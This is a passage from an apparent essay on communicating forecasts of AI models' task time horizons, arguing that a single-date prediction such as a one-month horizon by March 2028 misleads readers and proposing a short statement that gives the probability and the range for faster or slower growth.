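A 16-hour model's successors would reach 67 hours in six months if growth were 1.5 times faster than expected, and 30 hours if it were 1.5 times slower. Naming these figures in advance makes it harder for the forecaster to explain away a surprise later. The statement gives the result for steady growth separately from the range for changing growth, so it doesn't need Lohn's three numbers. Readers can then decide for themselves how much to trust the trend.

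Compare this with a one-line version: "AI models will reach a one-month time horizon by March 2028."

A reader would probably take March 2028 to mean that models will almost certainly cross the threshold by then. Even if growth stays steady, the chance of that is only about even. Another reader might conclude that 14 months remain to prepare, when the planning range begins in less than six. If the crossing came in early 2029, people would say the forecast had failed, although that date is well inside the planning range.

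The line would also mislead readers about what the AI could do, because "a one-month time horizon" sounds like the ability to do a month's work reliably. If success falls off with task length as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's success rate would already be down to 80% on tasks of about 17 hours. Readers might also assume that danger begins the day the AI crosses the threshold, since the line leaves out that someone chose the threshold by judgement.

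Busy officials may still read only the first few lines of a long statement. A short version can avoid the worst of these errors: "If growth stays steady, there is about an even chance that by March 2028 AI models will complete month-long software tasks half the time. If growth speeds up or slows down, this could happen as early as June 2027, after July 2029, or never."
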